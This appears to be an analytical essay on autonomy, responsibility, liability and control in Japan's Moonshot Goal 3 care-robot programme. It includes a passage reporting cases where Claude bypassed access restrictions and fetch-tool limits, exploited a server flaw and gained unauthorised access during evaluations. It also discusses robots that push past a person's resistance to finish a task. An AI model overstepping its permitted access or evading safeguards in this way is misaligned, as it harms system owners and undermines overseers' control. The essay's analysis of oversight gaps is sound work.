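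Robots may also divide people by wealth, because families who can afford one could gain free time and a better quality of life while others gain nothing. Public subsidies would help, but the members pointed out that some older people would still struggle to use the machines, as some do with smartphones today.

The chapter ends with the members' conclusion that Japanese society will probably have to accept AI robots to make up for a shortage of labour. They cite forecasts that by 2050 the working-age population will be about 55 million, almost 20 million fewer than in 2020, and that 37% of the population will be 65 or older. Not enough foreign workers may come, and young Japanese people may leave to work abroad.

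People can accept a robot out of necessity without trusting it. Someone who lets a robot lift her because no carer is available has decided that this is better than staying in bed, but she may still think it is dangerous. Necessity can also weaken the pressure on manufacturers, since dissatisfied users have no alternative. But refusing robots could leave people without care, and reluctant users may come to trust them for good reasons. Researchers could distinguish trust from necessity by offering people a real choice between a robot and a human carer, and recording who refuses the robot and why. If they wait until there are too few carers to offer that choice, they will learn very little about trust from widespread use.

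## What does Goal 3 say about robots that decide for themselves?

Goal 3's fullest discussion of autonomy is in the second chapter of the ELSI report, which the study group based on talks with the eight projects then running. The members distinguished automatic robots, which carry out what a person has decided, from autonomous robots, which make the decision themselves. They used "autonomous" only in the engineering sense. Philosophers such as Kant connect autonomy with consciousness, reason and morality, and the members did not expect robots to match people in these respects even by 2050.

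### From limited choices to open environments

The members assumed that a robot of 2030 would do much of its work alone, with some outside help such as remote operation. It would act in a particular place, for a limited time and with a limited set of options. A person would give a robot of 2050 a purpose, and the robot would work out for itself how to achieve it, in an open environment where nobody had listed the options beforehand. The members compared the earlier robot to something kept inside a fence and the later one to something released into the wild. They thought the later robot would have to be more flexible and reliable, and would also need safety mechanisms for unexpected events, insurance, contracts and public agreement about its use.

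Learning could also make robots more autonomous. People now generally prepare the data that robots learn from. A future robot might walk around collecting its own data and behave differently after learning from them, which would change what it encountered next. Each round of learning could take its behaviour further from what its developers had tested.

The members expected the division of work between people and robots to vary by field. Surgical robots only reproduce a surgeon's hand movements, so the surgeon is responsible for what they do. Disasters often create new situations, so people would have to stay involved. The members thought reliable remote operation would be an excellent result for the next ten years. A robot doing experiments far from Earth might have to decide more for itself, because instructions take time to arrive and scientists' intuitions come from working under gravity.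 Yoshitaka Ushiku, who ran one of the projects on automated science, wanted AI to suggest discoveries and point out weaknesses in papers, but he wanted people to decide what to submit and publish.

### Why people remain responsible

When someone operates a robot directly, existing law can treat it as a tool and hold the operator responsible. This becomes harder once a robot chooses its own actions and its standards for choosing drift from the original settings. The members traced responsibility back to the people who give the robot its goal and decide how much freedom it has in pursuing it. If the robot causes harm within that freedom, they attributed the mistake to those people. In their view, the people and organisations involved are therefore responsible according to their roles. The members also cited the information ethicist Luciano Floridi, who thinks a machine can be autonomous and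 act as an agent, but that this does not settle whether it is responsible.

The argument depends on people continuing to set the goals. The members left this open for 2050 in the chapter's summary, but elsewhere they suggested that robots would probably never set their own goals. If robots did, the members thought this might be an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, and that ELSI work would have to cover it. They mentioned Elon Musk as someone who often raises this risk, but did not discuss how such a robot might come about or how anyone would notice.

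The members were more specific about robots that keep a human goal but gain more freedom in how they pursue it. Such a robot might rebuild its own functions, write its own programs or alter its body with various materials, and people might be hurt as a result. The members concluded that the debate would eventually be about how to limit a robot's freedom of action. This conclusion is sound, but they did not suggest how to limit it. Their legal analysis deals mainly with rules and compensation.

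### Fitting robots to laws written for people

Lawmakers rely on people to interpret laws sensibly. Japanese law bans drinking under the age of twenty, but no police officer will take action against a schoolchild who sips spiced sake at New Year. A robot might apply laws literally. If all the human drivers on a road are slightly over the speed limit, a self-driving car that obeys the limit could cause traffic jams or collisions.

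The members described three possible solutions:

- Developers could let robots interpret rules flexibly, as people do. Robots would then follow their programming less faithfully, and people would find it harder to predict what they do.
- Lawmakers could make laws so precise that robots could safely follow them to the letter. The drinking ban, for example, would need an exception for ceremonies. This would mean amending an enormous number of laws, including some in fields where nobody uses robots.
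- Lawmakers could write separate rules for robots and specify which rules take priority. Self-driving cars would always keep to the speed limit and a fixed route, and people would have to avoid them and not park on the route.

Separate rules would probably give people the most control, because a robot with fixed behaviour is easier to predict and test. But they also require some effort from everyone else, and nobody can expect a patient with dementia to learn how to behave around a robot the way drivers can learn to keep a bus route clear. The present program seems closer to flexible interpretation, since MEXT wants robots that consider the situation and ethical aspects when they act. If the projects succeed, their robots will be less predictable, as the members described.

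### Compensation and insurance

According to the members, few scholars seriously propose making robots legal persons, mainly because people with bad intentions could hide behind them. But the members saw one practical use for the idea, in compensating victims of driverless car accidents. In Japan, the person who runs a car, usually its owner, has to compensate accident victims even without being at fault. The owner can then claim the money back from the manufacturer if the car was defective, so the victim doesn't have to wait while the owner and manufacturer argue. A driverless car that anyone can use may have no obvious owner or operator, so the law could make the car itself the legal person that pays first. The car would presumably need insurance or money of its own.

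This status would only be a tool for paying victims. It would not imply that the car can reason, feel or suffer, which the members treated as a separate question. People may find it harder to keep the two questions separate with humanoids. According to the program's Goal 3 page, Tetsuya Ogata's team wants its care robot to communicate through "emotions generated from its own embodied system".

Insurance has a different weakness, which is that companies could take risks at the insurers' expense. An insurer that pays for an accident can normally recover the money from the insured company if its product did not work as it should, which gives the company a reason to be careful. But insurers don't understand the most advanced AI, so they may be unable to show that a product was at fault. The members also considered a policy more like life insurance that would pay automatically whenever a robot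 hurt someone. Victims would get their money sooner, but developers would have less reason to prevent injuries unless their premiums rose with their accident rates.

### Soft law, hard law and the EU's ban

Soft law consists of guidelines and voluntary rules that many people follow although the state does not enforce them. The members thought soft law could work well while nobody knows how far the technology will develop, because a binding law can still affect the field ten years later. They wanted hard law, which the state enforces, for clear cases such as violations of human rights. Japan has begun to combine the two, with guidelines for AI businesses in April 2024 and a law to promote AI research and use in June 2025.

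The members thought the EU had decided in advance what outcome it wanted. They feared that the AI Act's ban on some kinds of emotion recognition might stop a personnel department from using a survey to find unhappy staff, and would probably stop a robot from looking for employees in a bad mood and advising them. They reasoned that if EU lawmakers disapproved of emotional interaction with machines in general, robot care itself would fit badly with the Act.

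The wording is narrower than this. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* bans systems that infer emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", with an exception for medical or safety reasons. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group, says the ban covers inferences from biometric data such as facial expressions, which would exclude an ordinary staff survey. The law firm Freshfields notes that the European Commission wants a case-by-case assessment. So the members were probably right about the office robot if it reads faces, but too worried about care. A robot that recognises a patient's pain could qualify for the medical exception, and a private home is not normally a workplace. Care homes are less clear because staff work there, and a robot that watches patients' faces will also see the carers' faces.

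The members also raised the Act's ban on subliminal or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause serious harm. They did not apply it to a particular project, but Shingo Shimoda's was an obvious candidate because it aimed to help people decide what they want by stimulating their unconscious thought processes. The project's medical uses, such as helping people with Parkinson's disease stand up, were intended to benefit patients and would be unlikely to cause the serious harm that the ban requires. A commercial robot that used similar methods to sell things might cause such harm.

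### An illustration: an injury during a nappy change

Ogata's team aims to have a robot change a patient's nappy by 2030. The following accident is invented to show how the members' reasoning would apply.

A carer asks the robot to change a woman who has a stiff hip, then turns to the next bed. The robot has learned that patients are easier to turn if it bends their knee and hip first. It bends her leg further than her hip allows and breaks a bone.

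The carer set the immediate goal, and the care home's manager set the broader one by deciding to use the robot for this job. Nobody told the robot to bend the leg that far, but several people gave it the freedom to do so. The manufacturer decided how the robot learns and which movements and forces it can use. The manager let it work on patients with stiff joints without a carer beside it. The carer may have known about the hip and not mentioned it. The members' principle applies to all these people, but it doesn't settle how much blame each should bear.

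The woman could claim against the manufacturer under product liability law, but she would have to show that the robot was defective. If it had learned the movement from staff at this home, the manufacturer could argue that it had no defect when it was delivered. A rule like the one for cars would help her, because the care home would pay at once and then try to recover the money, but the members described that rule only for vehicles. The manufacturer's insurer might also pay and then want to know whether the product was at fault. It would need a record of what the robot sensed, what it had learned and why it chose that movement.

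### Can a robot with a human goal still go wrong?

All these payments come after the bone has broken. Liability can prevent some accidents, because a company that expects to pay has a reason to build a safer robot. But this reason is weaker if nobody can prove what went wrong, a problem the members feared with insurers. A limit on how far the robot may bend a patient's joints would have protected the woman more directly.

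The example also shows why a human goal is not enough. The carer's request was reasonable, but the robot harmed the patient while trying to fulfil it. Something similar already happens with software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's AI model, Claude, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others, Claude used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website and exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effects on the outside world.

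Earlier in the year, the company had reported more serious incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to weak operational security and partly to problems with the models, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The ELSI members considered this kind of failure possible, where an AI system chooses harmful means without inventing its own final goal.

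These cases involve software agents, so they shouldn't be used to estimate how often care robots would injure people. A robot has one body, moves at a limited speed and usually works where someone can see it. Developers can also restrict the robots of 2030 much as the members imagined, by choosing the rooms, patients and permitted movements and having a person stand nearby. Kensuke Harada's construction humanoid could inspect areas that people have left. In such settings, a robot could choose a bad method without hurting anyone.

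This is a good reply for the first robots, but it depends on the restrictions working. In the incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026, the models reached the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured. The testers had deliberately switched off safeguards against hacking, which made the mistake more serious. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to the later cases by restricting the models further, cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. A care home can't separate a robot from the patient it is lifting, so it would have to restrict the robot's movements instead. Supervision would matter more there, yet the 2030 target now mentions human assistance rather than supervision. Goal 3 aims for robots that work without most of these restrictions by 2050.

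### Robots that choose what to learn

Jun Morimoto of Kyoto University leads one of the present program's specialised projects. His humanoid "will determine what to try next" and gradually extend its abilities through experience, without people teaching it each movement. One part of the system interprets the surroundings and selects an action, and another generates the whole-body movement. By 2030 the team wants to show a cycle of growth in which the robot uses past experience to learn new movements. Kuniyoshi's slides list dismantling objects and skateboarding among the planned tests.

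This is close to the learning loop that the ELSI members expected to make robots considerably more autonomous, and it may arrive well before 2050. It is consistent with their claim that people set the goals, because Morimoto's team decides that the robot should become more capable. But the robot would choose many of the smaller goals, such as which skill to practise next. Yoshinobu Kawahara's project also involves robots that update intermediate goals during a task. If an intermediate goal counts as part of the means, the members' claim remains true, but people have less control than it implies, because those who set the final goal may not know what the robot will practise on the way.

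The risk depends on where the robot practises. A robot that falls off a skateboard in an empty laboratory damages only itself, but one that tries a new way of lifting a patient could injure that patient. The published summaries of Morimoto's project do not describe limits on what the robot may try, or a test it must pass before using a new skill near people. The robot would have to retake such a test regularly, because its behaviour may change after it passes.

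If he receives more money, Kuniyoshi would also like to fund research on robots that judge and act for themselves when communications fail. Such robots are needed, particularly at disaster sites, where the ELSI members expected people to operate robots remotely. If the connection breaks, the operator can no longer see what the robot is doing or stop it.

Switching off is not always safe. An inspection robot can usually stand still, but one holding a patient halfway out of bed has to put her down first, so it needs some judgement of its own even to stop safely. That judgement could also allow it to continue the whole job while nobody can intervene. Kuniyoshi's slides do not specify whether the robot should finish, withdraw or only make the situation safe, a choice that matters more for control than how good the robot's judgement is.

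### Stopping, overriding, recording and retesting

The ELSI report sets no technical requirements. The table shows what the current program's main documents contain: the call for proposals, MEXT's draft research concept, Kuniyoshi's slides and the project summaries on the Goal 3 page.

| Control measure | What the documents contain |
|---|---|
| Stopping the robot | No requirement. Kuniyoshi's slides mention automatic slowing and stopping near people, but only in a survey of why industries might want humanoids. |
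| Overriding its decisions | No requirement. The 2030 target allows human assistance without giving the helper the power to take over. |
| Recording what it sensed, learned and decided | No requirement. |
| Testing learned behaviour | Integrated and specialised projects must propose tasks, conditions and disturbances for a demonstration. There is no requirement to test again after further learning. |

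Individual teams may have their own rules, and researchers normally fit large robots with an emergency stop. But the program does not require teams to show that the stop works during a difficult task or after the robot has learned new behaviour.

The demonstrations could even encourage the wrong behaviour. In the call for proposals, Kuniyoshi gives the example of a robot that helps someone dress. The robot should finish the job as far as possible even if clothes are missing from the drawer, a button comes undone or a sleeve is inside out. The example includes appropriate interaction with the person, but the disturbances all involve the clothes. If the person pushes the robot's hand away, they may be asking it to stop, but a robot trained mainly to finish may treat the push as another disturbance to overcome. The teams could add this case to their demonstrations and count stopping as the correct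 result. Kuniyoshi could also require this at the interim evaluation in 2028, when he can revise every project's plan.
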